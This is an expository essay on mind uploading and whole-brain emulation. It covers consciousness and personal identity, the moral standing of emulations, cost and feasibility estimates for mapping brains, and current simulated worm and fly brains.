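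Schwitzgebel's *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* distinguishes two forms of biological naturalism. One is the view that computers will never match some ability that consciousness requires, and the other is that they might match every ability and still lack experience because of what they are made of. A successful emulation behaves like a person by definition, so only the second form could count against it. Schwitzgebel doubts the second form because intelligent aliens have plausibly evolved with quite different chemistry, and it would be a strange coincidence if only creatures like us were conscious. That form would also mean that consciousness plays no important role in thinking or behaviour, since a system without it could do just as well.

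Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, gives a different reason to care about hardware. According to the theory, a system is conscious to the extent that its physical parts affect one another as a unified whole, and a quantity called Φ (phi) measures this. Two machines with the same outputs can differ greatly in Φ, and a network whose signals only flow forwards has a Φ of zero. Supporters of the theory expect an ordinary computer to have almost no consciousness even while it runs a perfect emulation of a brain, because its physical circuits are not connected like the network it simulates. Electronic neurons wired together like the originals might have a much higher Φ. A patient with an electronic brain could then remain conscious while Moravec's patient, running on a computer, did not.

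The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out in 2014 that a simple, regular network of logic gates could have a higher Φ than a human brain while doing nothing intelligent. Tononi accepted that such a network would be conscious, which most people will find at least as hard to believe as Joe being mistaken about his headache.

### Anna and Ben

Suppose that emulations and electronic brains are conscious. Surgeons replace 1% of Anna's brain with electronics every month for 100 months. Ben's brain is frozen, sliced and scanned, which destroys it, and technicians run two copies of a program built from the scan. Both copies remember Ben's childhood and believe they are Ben. Has Anna survived, and has Ben?

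It does not help that the copies are exactly like Ben. Killing a man is no less serious because he has a perfect twin. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, concludes that having the right functional organisation could be enough for consciousness but is not enough for identity. Philosophers have proposed several accounts of what else survival requires:

| View | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily continuity: the same living brain or organism must persist | Dies at some point during the replacement | Dies |
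| Psychological continuity: memories and character must carry over to exactly one successor | Survives | Dies, but would have survived with one copy |
| Parfit: identity is not what matters | Keeps what matters | Keeps what matters, twice over |

The case for Anna's survival is a chain. Write Annaₙ for the person after n months:

1. For every n from 0 to 99, Annaₙ₊₁ is the same person as Annaₙ.
2. If so, Anna₁₀₀ is the same person as Anna₀.
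3. Anna has therefore survived.

Step 2 follows from the logic of identity, so a critic has to reject step 1. But if replacing 1% of a brain can kill someone, the same question arises for 0.1%, and eventually for a single neuron. A critic could say instead that survival comes in degrees and that Anna slowly dies. Chalmers replies that the brain replaces its own matter during life, and nobody thinks this kills people. The comparison is imperfect, and a defender of bodily continuity can object that an organism that renews its molecules is still an organism. Chalmers relies more on the fact that Anna can stay awake throughout, with one unbroken stream of consciousness, which he regards as an extremely strong basis for saying that a person continues.

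In Ben's case, there is also a powerful argument against survival. If the scan had left his brain intact, Ben would get up from the table, and most people would call the program a copy. Destroying Ben afterwards could hardly turn the copy into him, so it is unclear why destroying him during the scan should do so.

One reply is that Ben survives as whatever continues him most closely, which is his body if it lives and the program if it doesn't. On this view, Ben's survival depends on events elsewhere. He lives if a technician starts one copy, but he is dead if a colleague in another building starts a second, although nothing about the first copy has changed. The two copies can't both be Ben, because they would then be the same person as each other, and they will soon have different experiences and memories.

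The philosopher Derek Parfit drew a more radical conclusion from cases like this. He considered a person whose two brain hemispheres go into separate bodies, each with the person's memories and character. Neither of the resulting people is identical to the original, but Parfit denied that this is as bad as death. The original has the same relation to each successor that a person ordinarily has to their later self, and Parfit thought this relation is what people should care about. Ben could then regard the two copies much as he would regard himself tomorrow. Chalmers applies Parfit's idea to uploading, which Parfit did not discuss, and considers the idea the best reply available to someone who thinks uploaded people survive. It leaves practical questions open, such as which copy owns Ben's house.

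Parfit's view is the most convincing of the three on Ben's case, because it does not make his fate depend on whether a second copy exists. It also gives a sensible account of backups. If Ben dies in an accident and someone starts a copy made last week, the loss is a week of memories. On the bodily view, the backup does nothing for Ben, though it might console his family.

Anna's case and Ben's are also harder to distinguish than they first appear. If Anna survives replacement over 100 months, she presumably survives it over hours or minutes, and instant replacement is the limit of the same series. A pessimist can answer that a person survives because of the partly biological stages in between, which Ben's procedure lacks. Chalmers is reasonably confident that a person would survive gradual replacement, but he would hesitate to undergo a destructive scan.

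Philosophers disagree about whether the person would survive. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers that included a question about a teleporter that destroys a person and rebuilds them from new matter. In that survey, 38% leaned towards survival and 31% towards death. The 2020 edition included a question directly about uploading, and slightly more than half of respondents chose death, while about a quarter chose survival.

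### The moral standing of emulations

An emulation could deserve decent treatment without being the same person as the human it was copied from. Bradley and Saad (2025) hold in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that a system merits moral consideration if there is a non-negligible chance that it has interests. By that standard, even someone who mostly agrees with Seth should be cautious, because Seth does not rule out conscious machines.

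The first emulations might be badly flawed. Bradley and Saad describe a fictional one called Emma, which a company builds in 2080 by averaging the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. At first her processing is too chaotic for beliefs or desires. After the equivalent of several million years of biological processing, she is in a state like a dream or psychosis, plausibly with a disjointed stream of emotions and sensations. At this stage she can do no useful work, but she may well be able to suffer. She becomes coherent only after another million years or so. Trial and error on human emulations could therefore do great harm before anyone had a working product.

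Success would bring different problems. To make Emma safe, the company confines her, watches her and modifies her goals, which would normally be serious wrongs if done to a person. Bradley and Saad conclude that developers should delay building such systems until somebody has worked out how to treat them ethically. They do not argue for releasing the systems without safeguards.

A paused emulation has no experiences, so it cannot suffer. Chalmers compares reviving a preserved brain to waking someone from a long coma, and a pause seems similar if somebody eventually ends it. Never restarting the emulation would deprive it of the rest of its life, much as deleting it would. A person who agreed to a pause would also have to trust the computer's owner completely.

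### Who would take part in a singularity?

An intelligence explosion does not require consciousness. Seth defines intelligence by what a system can do, and accepts that a sufficiently accurate simulation may count as genuinely intelligent even if it feels nothing. An unconscious emulation of an engineer could design a better chip. Good's feedback loop and Vinge's limit to prediction are therefore compatible with every view of consciousness described here, as long as the emulation matches the engineer's abilities.

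Kurzweil's singularity is more vulnerable because he promises that people themselves will join in. Moravec had the same hope, and asked whether "you and I, personally" could share in the world that intelligent machines would make. Transhumanists want technology to carry people beyond human limits, and *The personal identity dilemma for transhumanism* (2024) describes uploading and the replacement of neurons as essential to the later stages of that project. If uploads are unconscious, nobody would be there to enjoy the result. If they are conscious but are new people, they would enjoy it, but the people who were scanned would be dead.

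People might go ahead with replacement without knowing whether the same conscious person would survive it. Chalmers predicts that once friends and relatives have had partial replacements and behave normally, almost everyone will believe that these patients are still conscious and still themselves. He is probably right, but people would believe this whether or not it was true, because the patients would behave the same either way.

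## How would a human brain be scanned and turned into a program?

Nobody can yet scan a real human brain and turn it into a program, as the technicians did with Ben's. Laboratories have mapped whole insect brains synapse by synapse, but the largest human sample mapped this way is about a millionth of a brain. One of today's fastest electron microscopes would need around 200,000 years to image the rest. Even a complete wiring map would lack much of what a working program needs, including the rules by which synapses change as a person learns.

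The full process has seven steps:

1. Preserve the brain. Technicians pump a chemical fixative through the blood vessels around the time of death, before the tissue decays.
2. Cut the tissue into extremely thin slices, or swell it in a gel.
3. Image it under a microscope.
4. Trace the neurons. Software follows each cell from image to image and marks its synapses.
5. Correct the software's mistakes.
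6. Assign a type to each neuron and a strength to each synapse.
7. Fit the model, by adjusting its remaining numbers until its activity matches recordings from living brains.

Steps 1 to 5 produce a connectome. The last two steps turn it into something a computer can run, and they are much less developed.

### Electron microscopy

Synapses are 200 to 800 nanometres wide and the thinnest axons about 50. To follow them, researchers want voxels (three-dimensional pixels) 10 to 20 nanometres across. Ordinary light microscopes cannot separate points closer than about 250 nanometres, so nearly all existing connectomes come from electron microscopes. Technicians stain the tissue with heavy metals, which make cell membranes stand out in the electron beam. They then image slices 30 to 100 nanometres thick, or repeatedly shave a block of tissue and image each new surface.

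The fastest machines split the beam into 91 smaller ones that scan side by side. Zanichelli and colleagues give their peak speed as 3.6 billion voxels per second, but downtime and sample changes reduce the average to between 100 and 200 million. A mouse brain has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres, or 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels at 10 nanometres. At the higher speed, one microscope would need:

(5 × 10¹⁷) ÷ (2 × 10⁸ per second) = 2.5 × 10⁹ seconds ≈ 80 years

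Twenty microscopes would therefore take four years to scan a whole mouse brain. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds medical research, estimated that the same number would take about five years. Nobody has imaged a whole mouse brain at this resolution, although some writing on emulation mentions the scan as if it had already happened.

A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, 2,400 times that of a mouse brain:

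80 × 2,400 = 192,000 microscope-years

100 × 2,400 = 240,000 microscope-years

Even at the lower figure, finishing within ten years would require about 19,000 microscopes. At $0.5 million to $10 million each, they would cost $10 billion to $190 billion, excluding maintenance.

These figures may be too low. At 100 million voxels per second, the scan would take twice as long. Zanichelli and colleagues also estimate, based on the pace of a current project, that scanning a mouse brain would take 40 to 50 microscopes five years, which implies roughly half a million microscope-years for a human brain.

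The images would fill about 2.4 zettabytes (2.4 × 10²¹ bytes), around 15% of the world's estimated digital storage capacity in 2025. However, researchers have compressed such images 128-fold without spoiling the tracing, which would reduce the total to about 19 exabytes. The largest data centres already hold several exabytes each. Storage would be expensive, but a smaller obstacle than the microscopes.

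### Expansion microscopy

Expansion microscopy enlarges the tissue so that its fine detail is visible under a light microscope. Technicians soak the tissue in chemicals that form a gel, similar to the absorbent material in nappies. They then soften the tissue and add water, which makes the gel swell in every direction and pull the tissue's molecules apart. After a 16-fold expansion, two points that were 20 nanometres apart are 320 nanometres apart, which is far enough for a light microscope to distinguish them.

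LICONN, a method from 2025, uses this approach to trace every neuron in a sample. It can distinguish details about 20 nanometres apart sideways and 50 in depth. Zanichelli and colleagues report that its reconstructions were about as accurate as those from electron microscopy. Fluorescent antibodies can also mark particular proteins in the same tissue, which shows, for example, whether a synapse excites or inhibits the receiving cell. This is often hard to tell from an electron microscope's grey images.

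LICONN's microscope took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. Running all year, it would cover about 1.35 cubic millimetres, so a human brain would take:

1,200,000 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 890,000 microscope-years

LICONN is slower than electron microscopy, but its developers used a standard and fairly cheap microscope. A faster microscope, ExA-SPIM, records 946 million voxels per second, compared with LICONN's 17 million. If engineers could combine that speed with LICONN's resolution, the total imaging time would fall 56-fold, to about 16,000 microscope-years. Finishing in ten years would then require 1,600 ExA-SPIM microscopes. At $175,000 to $250,000 each, they would cost $280 million to $400 million.

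| Method | Mouse brain (microscope-years) | Human brain (microscope-years) |
|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy, 200 million voxels per second | 80 | 190,000 |
| Electron microscopy, Wellcome's 20 microscopes for five years | 100 | 240,000 |
| Electron microscopy, 45 microscopes for five years | 225 | 540,000 |
| LICONN at its present speed | 370 | 890,000 |
| LICONN at ExA-SPIM's speed (hypothetical) | 7 | 16,000 |

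The last row describes a microscope that does not exist. ExA-SPIM has so far resolved only about 250 nanometres sideways, even in expanded tissue, and a new lens should reach 50 to 150 nanometres, which is still too coarse. The row also assumes only one pass over the tissue. If researchers had to wash out the dyes and image the tissue again ten times to identify enough proteins, the total would rise to 160,000 microscope-years, close to the figure for electron microscopy.

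Handling the expanded tissue would also be difficult. Expanding a brain 16-fold in each dimension increases its volume 4,096-fold, so 1.2 litres of brain would become about 4,900 litres of gel. Nobody has tried expansion on anything like this scale, and distortions and differences between batches remain unsolved problems.

X-rays penetrate much thicker tissue. An Asian-Pacific collaboration called SYNAPSE has scanned tissue at one cubic millimetre per minute. At that rate, a single beamline could scan a human brain in 2.3 years. But its target resolution is 300 nanometres, fine enough to show where cells lie and long fibres run, but not to identify individual synapses. X-ray microscopes have resolved synapses only in tiny samples.

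### Tracing the neurons

One millimetre of axon can run through 50,000 images. The best alignment software misaligns about 0.06% of neighbouring image pairs, so the axon would cross about 30 misalignments. At each one, the tracing program may lose the axon, which splits one neuron into two, or follow a neighbouring axon, which merges two neurons into one. A single merger can add thousands of connections that don't exist in the brain.

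People have traditionally corrected these errors by hand. According to Schons, a fruit fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes to proofread, but a large mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. In the cubic millimetre of human cortex, experts spent over 3.5 hours on each neuron, even though most of its branches lay outside the sample. At that rate, proofreading the human brain's 86 billion neurons would take 300 billion hours, or 150 million working years.

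PATHFINDER, which Google Research released in 2025, automates much of this work. It generates many possible ways of joining the fragments of a neuron. A second network, trained on thousands of human-checked neurons, then scores how much each assembly looks like a real cell, based on features such as branching and proportions. This made proofreading 84 times faster on high-quality electron microscope images, at about 67,200 cubic micrometres per hour. An 84-fold speed-up would still leave 1.8 million working years of proofreading for a human brain, so error correction would have to become almost fully automatic.

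E11 Bio, an American non-profit, wants to make neurons easier to tell apart. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) describes its method, PRISM. Viruses carry genes for 18 harmless marker proteins into the neurons, and each neuron makes a random combination of them, which serves as its barcode. Each protein is either present or absent, so there are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, possible barcodes. Technicians expand the tissue and stain for the proteins a few at a time. If a slice is missing, software can match the barcodes on either side of the gap.

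In a sample of mouse hippocampus, barcodes made automatic tracing eight times as accurate as a single colour did. The sample was about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre, 50,000 times smaller than a mouse brain. Payne planned to increase the volume roughly tenfold each year and predicted a whole mouse connectome within five years, by the end of 2029. A 50,000-fold increase is a little under five tenfold steps, so E11 Bio would have to meet its target every year.

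With 18 proteins, about 270 of a mouse's 70 million neurons would share each barcode, though software could usually separate them by position. More proteins would reduce the overlap. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that with 25 proteins, about 10 million neurons in a human brain would share a barcode with a cell they connect to. That error rate compares well with current tracing methods.

A harder problem is that neurons have to make the proteins while they are alive, so anyone who wanted a barcoded scan of their own brain would need gene therapy in nearly every neuron before they died. Viruses injected into the blood reach only 5% to 20% of brain cells. PATHFINDER needs no gene therapy, which makes it the more plausible route to scanning people.

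### What a mouse connectome would cost

The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first roundworm map, in 1986, to around $100 in recent work on fruit flies and young zebrafish. Mouse neurons are larger and more tangled, and proofreading one can cost up to $1,000. Schons calculates that the full cost per neuron has to fall to $10 for a mouse and one cent for a human for a whole brain to cost about $1 billion. A chart in the summary by Zanichelli and colleagues projects about $1 per neuron by 2030. At that price, a mouse brain would cost $70 million and a human brain $86 billion.

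Wellcome's 2023 report *Scaling up connectomics* gave a far higher cost estimate for a mouse connectome and a timetable of up to 17 years. Most of the money was for proofreading, which was expected to take about 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time. In 2026 Schons argued that expansion microscopy, protein barcodes and PATHFINDER could produce a mouse connectome in about five years for $100 million.

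This figure can be roughly checked. Payne expects expansion microscopy to cost a tenth as much as electron microscopy, and newer software to cut the cost of tracing by a factor of 10 to 100. If PATHFINDER's 67,200 cubic micrometres per hour refers to an hour of a proofreader's time, a mouse brain would take 7.4 million hours, or about $74 million in wages at the roughly $10 an hour that outsourced proofreaders earn.

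| Stage | Wellcome, 2023 | With newer methods |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $200–300 million | $20–30 million |
| Alignment and automatic tracing | $800 million | $8–80 million |
| Proofreading | $7–21 billion | $74 million |
| Total | $8–22 billion | $102–184 million |

A cost of $100 million is possible, but only if the methods work as well on a whole brain as on small samples. The savings also come from different techniques, since the cheap imaging uses expanded tissue, while PATHFINDER's speed was measured on electron microscope images. The total leaves out the cost of developing the methods, and E11 Bio benefits from optimistic forecasts about its own technology. Elsewhere in the essay, Schons puts the first mouse connectome in the low hundreds of millions, which is easier to believe, and the first human one at about $100 billion.

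The main public effort is BRAIN CONNECTS, which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) launched in 2023 with $150 million for 11 projects. It aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to build the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033.

Two of its projects each target about 10 cubic millimetres, or 2% of a mouse brain. The Allen Institute in Seattle leads one, and Harvard leads the other, a $33 million project with Google and several universities. Changes in NIH priorities seem to have disrupted the Harvard project in early 2025, though Zanichelli and colleagues say the technical work appears to be continuing without NIH support. The New York Times (2025) reported that mapping a whole mouse brain would take decades or centuries with existing methods, and that researchers needed new techniques to finish in ten years.

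It is unclear how much of the NIH's original plan survives in late 2026. Its wider BRAIN Initiative is still offering grants, but The Transmitter's *Incredible shrinking grant deadlines at the BRAIN Initiative* (2026) quotes a former recipient who called the one-month deadline for a new round "crazy". Wellcome is another funder, and its *Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology* (2024) announces a grant for work towards complete maps of mammalian brains.

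Davi Bock's laboratory took the 21 million images behind the fruit fly connectome. Bock now wants to make the technique available for many smaller projects instead of attempting another giant map, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026).

Collins, Huffman and Koene (2025) expect that mouse connectomes could soon be feasible but regard human ones as a more distant goal (*Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics*). The costs support that view, since a mouse connectome now seems likely to cost about as much as an ordinary large scientific project, whereas a human one would need factories full of microscopes.

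### From a map to a program

A finished connectome would show which neurons connect, but a program also requires data on what each connection does. Researchers can estimate a synapse's strength from its size and a neuron's type from its shape. Antibody staining can reveal some of a synapse's chemistry, such as which receptors it has. Existing methods show around 20 proteins in one sample, and nobody knows whether a good model needs 20 or several hundred.

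Some chemical signals do not follow the brain's wiring. Neuropeptides are small proteins that neurons release into the surrounding fluid, where they can linger and affect any cell with the right receptor. The brain uses hundreds of such signalling chemicals. Roundworms that lack particular neuropeptides behave abnormally in many ways. A map of synapses would miss these effects. Fluorescent sensors let researchers watch these chemicals in a living brain, but they exist for only about 12 to 15 of them.

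Modellers have to estimate whatever the scan does not reveal. They run the model, compare its activity with recordings from living animals, and adjust the model's numbers to reduce the difference. Even a simple model neuron can have 100 to 10,000 adjustable numbers, so a human brain would have between 9 trillion and 860 trillion. Very different settings can produce the same activity, so a good match does not prove that the model works as the brain does, and the model may fail as soon as conditions change.

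Experiments that disturb the brain help narrow the possibilities. Optogenetics lets researchers switch on one neuron with light and see which others respond, which tells them more than watching the brain's ordinary activity. The most useful data come from recording an animal's brain and then scanning the same brain. Researchers at Harvard, Google and the Janelia research campus recorded 70,000 neurons in a young zebrafish while it performed tasks, then imaged its brain with an electron microscope. Such data could reveal how a neuron's structure and chemistry predict its behaviour. Modellers might then apply those relationships to human brains, which they can scan after death but could never record so fully.

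### The rules of learning

A connectome shows the synapses at the moment of death, but not how they would have changed next. A simple textbook rule for plasticity depends on which neuron fires first. If w is the strength of a synapse and Δt is the time between the two neurons' spikes, then:

Δw = A₊ e^(−Δt/τ₊) if the sending neuron fires first

Δw = −A₋ e^(−Δt/τ₋) if the receiving neuron fires first

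The synapse grows stronger in the first case and weaker in the second, and the effect is largest when the spikes are close together. A scan can provide an estimate of w, but it cannot directly show A₊ and A₋, which set the size of the change, or τ₊ and τ₋, which set how close together the spikes must be. These numbers differ between types of synapse, and real plasticity also depends on dopamine, sleep and which genes are active.

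Small errors in the plasticity rules would build up. If an error strengthened a synapse by an extra 0.1% every hour, the synapse would be 2.7 times as strong as it should be after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. An emulation could pass every test on its first day, then gradually become confused or turn into a different person. Leaving plasticity out would avoid this drift, but the emulation would be unable to learn.

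The rules by which synapses change are difficult to measure because the microscopes that show synapses in full detail destroy the tissue, so researchers can image each piece only once. In living animals they can watch a small number of synapses change, but Zanichelli and colleagues judge that researchers still largely cannot track such structural changes reliably. Experiments on neurons in a dish are easier to control but do not reproduce the conditions in a working brain.

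Each person's wiring is unique, but learning rules are probably much the same from person to person, so scientists might need to work them out only once rather than for every scan. Nobody knows how long this research into plasticity would take, and faster microscopes alone would not be enough.

### Why not record the living brain?

If researchers could record every neuron for long enough, they could infer much of what they cannot learn from a dead brain. They have not managed this in any animal. The best recordings cover about 80% of a young zebrafish's brain and half the neurons of a roundworm, and are usually too slow to detect individual spikes.

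Measuring 86 billion neurons 200 times a second would produce 17.2 trillion measurements per second. The best optical recordings in mice produce at most about 20 million. As with gradual replacement, light scattering and damage from electrodes prevent most of the brain from being measured.

"Neural dust" is a proposal to scatter tiny wireless sensors through the brain and use ultrasound to power them and read their signals. Researchers have tested early versions in the nerves and muscles of rodents. Even if engineers shrank the sensors to cubes 50 micrometres wide, one for every neuron would take up:

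86,000,000,000 × (0.05 mm)³ ≈ 10.8 million cubic millimetres

That is nearly 11 litres, nine times the volume of the brain. Each sensor would have to monitor many neurons or be far smaller than any now planned.

### Could nanobots scan a living brain?

A scan that left the brain intact would remove the most obvious objection to uploading. Existing scanners are far too coarse for this. The sharpest functional MRI machines resolve details a little under half a millimetre across, roughly a thousand times the width of a synapse. Kurzweil proposes instead sending billions of robots through the brain's capillaries to scan it from inside. No such robot exists, but we can work out what one would have to do.

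If ten billion robots shared the work, each would have to scan a cube of tissue about 49 micrometres wide, an eighth of the volume that LICONN's microscope imaged in 6.5 hours. Capillaries are only 5 to 10 micrometres wide, so a robot could be perhaps 3 micrometres across without blocking blood flow. Together the robots would take up 0.27 millilitres, well below the 1% of brain volume that Marblestone and colleagues thought instruments could safely displace. But each robot would need to fit a microscope, a computer, a power source and a transmitter into a space smaller than a red blood cell.

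Sending out the raw images would produce too much heat. If the scan took a month, the robots would have to transmit 7.4 × 10¹⁵ bits per second. At one picojoule per bit, which is optimistic for a wireless device, transmission would use 7.4 kilowatts. A human brain can shed only about 100 watts of heat, according to the rough estimate used earlier for electronic neurons.

The robots could instead trace the neurons themselves and transmit only the results. If each of roughly 100 trillion synapses took 100 bits to describe, the month's data would come to about 4 billion bits per second, and sending it would use only 4 milliwatts. But the tracing would use energy too. Assume 1,000 operations per voxel, which is modest for a neural network, and 0.1 picojoules per operation:

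(1.2 × 10²¹ voxels) × 1,000 × (10⁻¹³ joules) = 1.2 × 10¹¹ joules

Spread over a month, this energy would average 46 kilowatts. To stay within 100 watts, the scan would have to take 38 years, and the brain would change during that time. Better algorithms and chips might greatly reduce the energy needed, so heat does not rule out the idea.

It is harder to see how a robot inside a capillary could detect a synapse at all. Most synapses lie several micrometres or more beyond the capillary wall. Ordinary light cannot resolve them well enough at that distance, and sharper optical methods need fluorescent labels and strong lasers. Electron beams do not penetrate wet tissue. Ultrasound with a wavelength of 20 nanometres would need a frequency of 77 gigahertz, and the tissue would absorb it almost at once. A robot could leave the capillary and touch each synapse, but the gaps between brain cells are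 mostly tens of nanometres wide, so a robot 3 micrometres across would tear the tissue.

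## How well do the simulated brains built so far work?

No program yet reproduces everything an animal's brain does, even for a worm with 300 neurons. The most successful model of a brain so far is of a fruit fly's, and it correctly predicts much of what happens when a fly feeds or grooms itself. Researchers in China have run a model with as many neurons as a human brain, but they had to guess its wiring from an MRI scan.

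### A worm with 300 neurons

In 1986 John White and colleagues published a wiring diagram of the nervous system of *C. elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long. The diagram shows about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 connections from neurons to muscles and 600 gap junctions. Sceptics often ask why, 40 years later, nobody has turned it into a faithful digital worm. Modellers lacked data on how the neurons and their connections behave. They did have enough computing power, since Schons estimates that a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons.

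Recordings of the living worm could supply some of this data, but a crawling worm's head is hard to track because it swings by nearly twice its own width every second, and the best recordings cover only half the neurons. The 1986 diagram also combines several worms. Later maps showed that 40% to 50% of the connections can differ between worms, and nobody knows which of these differences matter.

Even a perfect wiring diagram would lead to some wrong predictions. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to activate single neurons in the worm's head and watched how the others responded. Their atlas covers 23,433 pairs of neurons, and the signals often did not follow the paths predicted from the wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues attribute the mismatch to signals that travel outside the synapses, such as neuropeptides, which no worm simulation yet includes.

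OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, tried to simulate the worm from its ion channels up to its muscles. Direct recordings existed for only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the volunteers used values from other species. Their virtual worm can crawl, but it cannot react to anything it meets because signals in the model pass only from the neurons to the body.

BAAIWorm, a Chinese model from 2024, closes that loop with 136 detailed neurons and a body with 96 muscles. It zigzags towards the source of a chemical much as a real worm does. When the researchers deleted the model's synapses or gap junctions, it moved forward less well, so the wiring contributes to the behaviour. However, they had checked only five of the neurons against electrical recordings from single cells. They also tuned the connections until the network's activity resembled that of a living worm, so the resemblance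 is partly due to the tuning. The model performs only this behaviour, whereas real worms also sleep, learn which smells signal food, and change their search pattern when food runs out.

Quilee Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, without using the wiring. The networks could predict a worm's brain activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. Judging by how fast the errors shrank with more data, predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. In 2023 another group proposed systematically stimulating every neuron in the worm to learn how each one responds to its inputs. This would take thousands of hours of experiments, which is a lot for one laboratory but modest for a large scientific project.

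### The fruit fly

In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the connectome of an adult fly's brain into a working model with about 127,400 neurons and 50 million synapses. They used the leaky integrate-and-fire equation, one of the simplest descriptions of a spiking neuron:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + I(t)

V is the neuron's voltage and I is the input from other neurons, in millivolts. The first term on the right is the leak, which pulls the voltage back to its resting value, V_rest, at a speed set by the time constant τ. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike and V resets. Each spike from another neuron changes I by w times the number of synapses between the two cells. The change is positive if the sending neuron is excitatory and negative if it is inhibitory, and it fades within milliseconds.

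Suppose that V_rest is −52 millivolts, the threshold is −45, τ is 20 milliseconds, w is 0.25 millivolts, and each input fades with a time constant of 5 milliseconds. A sugar-sensing neuron fires 100 times per second and has 80 excitatory synapses onto the model neuron. The average input is then:

I = 80 × 0.25 × 100 × 0.005 = 10 millivolts

If the input were steady, the voltage would climb towards −42 and cross the threshold after:

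20 × ln(10 ÷ 3) ≈ 24 milliseconds

The neuron would therefore fire about 40 times per second. Suppose that a bitter-sensing neuron fires at the same rate through 48 inhibitory synapses. It contributes −6 millivolts, which cuts the total input to 4 millivolts. The voltage settles at −48 millivolts, below the threshold, so the receiving neuron does not fire. In this way, the numbers and signs of the synapses alone can make a model fly accept sugar but reject sugar mixed with something bitter.

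Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron the same threshold and time constant, and every synapse the same strength, w. They used software that predicts a neuron's transmitter from electron microscope images to determine whether each connection was excitatory or inhibitory. They fitted only w, choosing it so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times per second would drive MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's proboscis (its feeding tube), to about 80% of its maximum firing rate.

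They then activated the model's taste neurons, and the touch neurons in its antennae, to see which other cells responded. They tested the results on real flies in three ways:

- They compared the predicted activity with recordings of glowing neurons.
- They silenced particular neurons in the model and checked whether silencing the same neurons in a fly had the same effect.
- They switched on neurons with light to see whether the predicted behaviour followed.

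The model was right in 91% of 164 predictions. The researchers also used it to find that a little-understood group of taste neurons suppresses feeding. These results are impressive for a model that omits so much detail, and they are the best evidence so far that a wiring diagram can reveal what a brain does.

But many of the predictions concerned whether a neuron was necessary for a response or could trigger it, which is much easier than predicting its spikes. Both circuits were also already well understood. The model's neurons have no activity of their own, so most of the simulated brain stays silent unless someone stimulates it. A real fly's brain is always active, and hunger or recent mating changes how it responds to the same taste.

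The method may also suit flies better than mammals. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that brains vary little from fly to fly and that wiring determines much of what their circuits do. In the mammalian cortex, more depends on learning.

### Eon Systems' virtual fly

In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. The company's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross called it "a copy of a biological brain", according to torre.news' *Scientists complete first-ever ‘virtual brain upload’*. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the claim more cautiously.

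Eon's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. The company joined Shiu's brain model to an existing virtual body with 87 joints. The two run in a loop:

1. Virtual food or dust activates the matching taste or touch neurons.
2. The brain model calculates 15 milliseconds of activity.
3. Software reads a handful of the neurons that carry commands out of the brain, and converts their activity into instructions such as turning, speeding up or grooming.
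4. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the body for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses.

A fly has over 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, but Eon Systems' engineers used only a few and chose by hand how strongly each would affect movement. The simulated brain therefore determines when the fly walks and where it turns, while the trained controllers determine how its legs move. The model also includes part of the fly's visual system, but Eon calls its activity somewhat "decorative" because it has little effect on what the fly does.

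Two weeks later Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington responded with a "digital sphinx", a fly's body controlled by a simulated worm's nervous system. They trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor neuron activity into movements of the fly's legs, and the sphinx learned to walk. Worms have no legs, so this ability must have come from the training. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga says that a random network might produce a walking fly too, and that Eon has not published enough detail to show that its model is any better. Shiu, who now works for Eon, accepted that Eon's fly is "not a full blown copy" and said he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

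The critics are right about the walking. Their objection is weaker for the grooming and feeding, where the signal passes through the fly's own wiring, from the touch or taste neurons to the command neurons. But Shiu's original model had already shown this without a body, so the video adds little evidence that the simulated brain is accurate. A better test would be to scramble the connectome and see whether the fly still cleans itself when dusty. The neuroscientist Benjamin Cowley suggests a similar control.

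### The male fly and the video games

Eon's fly needed ready-made controllers partly because its connectome stopped at the neck. It left out the nerve cord, which is similar to a spinal cord and turns the brain's commands into leg and wing movements. In September 2026 an international team published a map that includes both the brain and the nerve cord. Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome* describes it as the first finished connectome of a male fly's entire central nervous system.

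The male fly map contains 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types and took 44 person-years of work, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). Modellers can now follow a signal from the eyes to the legs without inventing the connection between brain and body. The map also shows that just under 5% of the neurons in the male brain are unique to males or take a different form in females, and that 12% are wired differently between the sexes. Even an accurate model of a female fly would therefore get some male behaviour wrong.

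Within days, people had posted videos online of the simulated fly playing Doom, Minecraft and the rhythm game Beat Saber. Some viewers thought that someone had uploaded a fly. Mineault looked at how the demonstrations worked and found that most of those with published code did not form a complete loop from the senses to movement. The Beat Saber fly had been over-trained on a single song and could not play others, because it made little use of what it saw.

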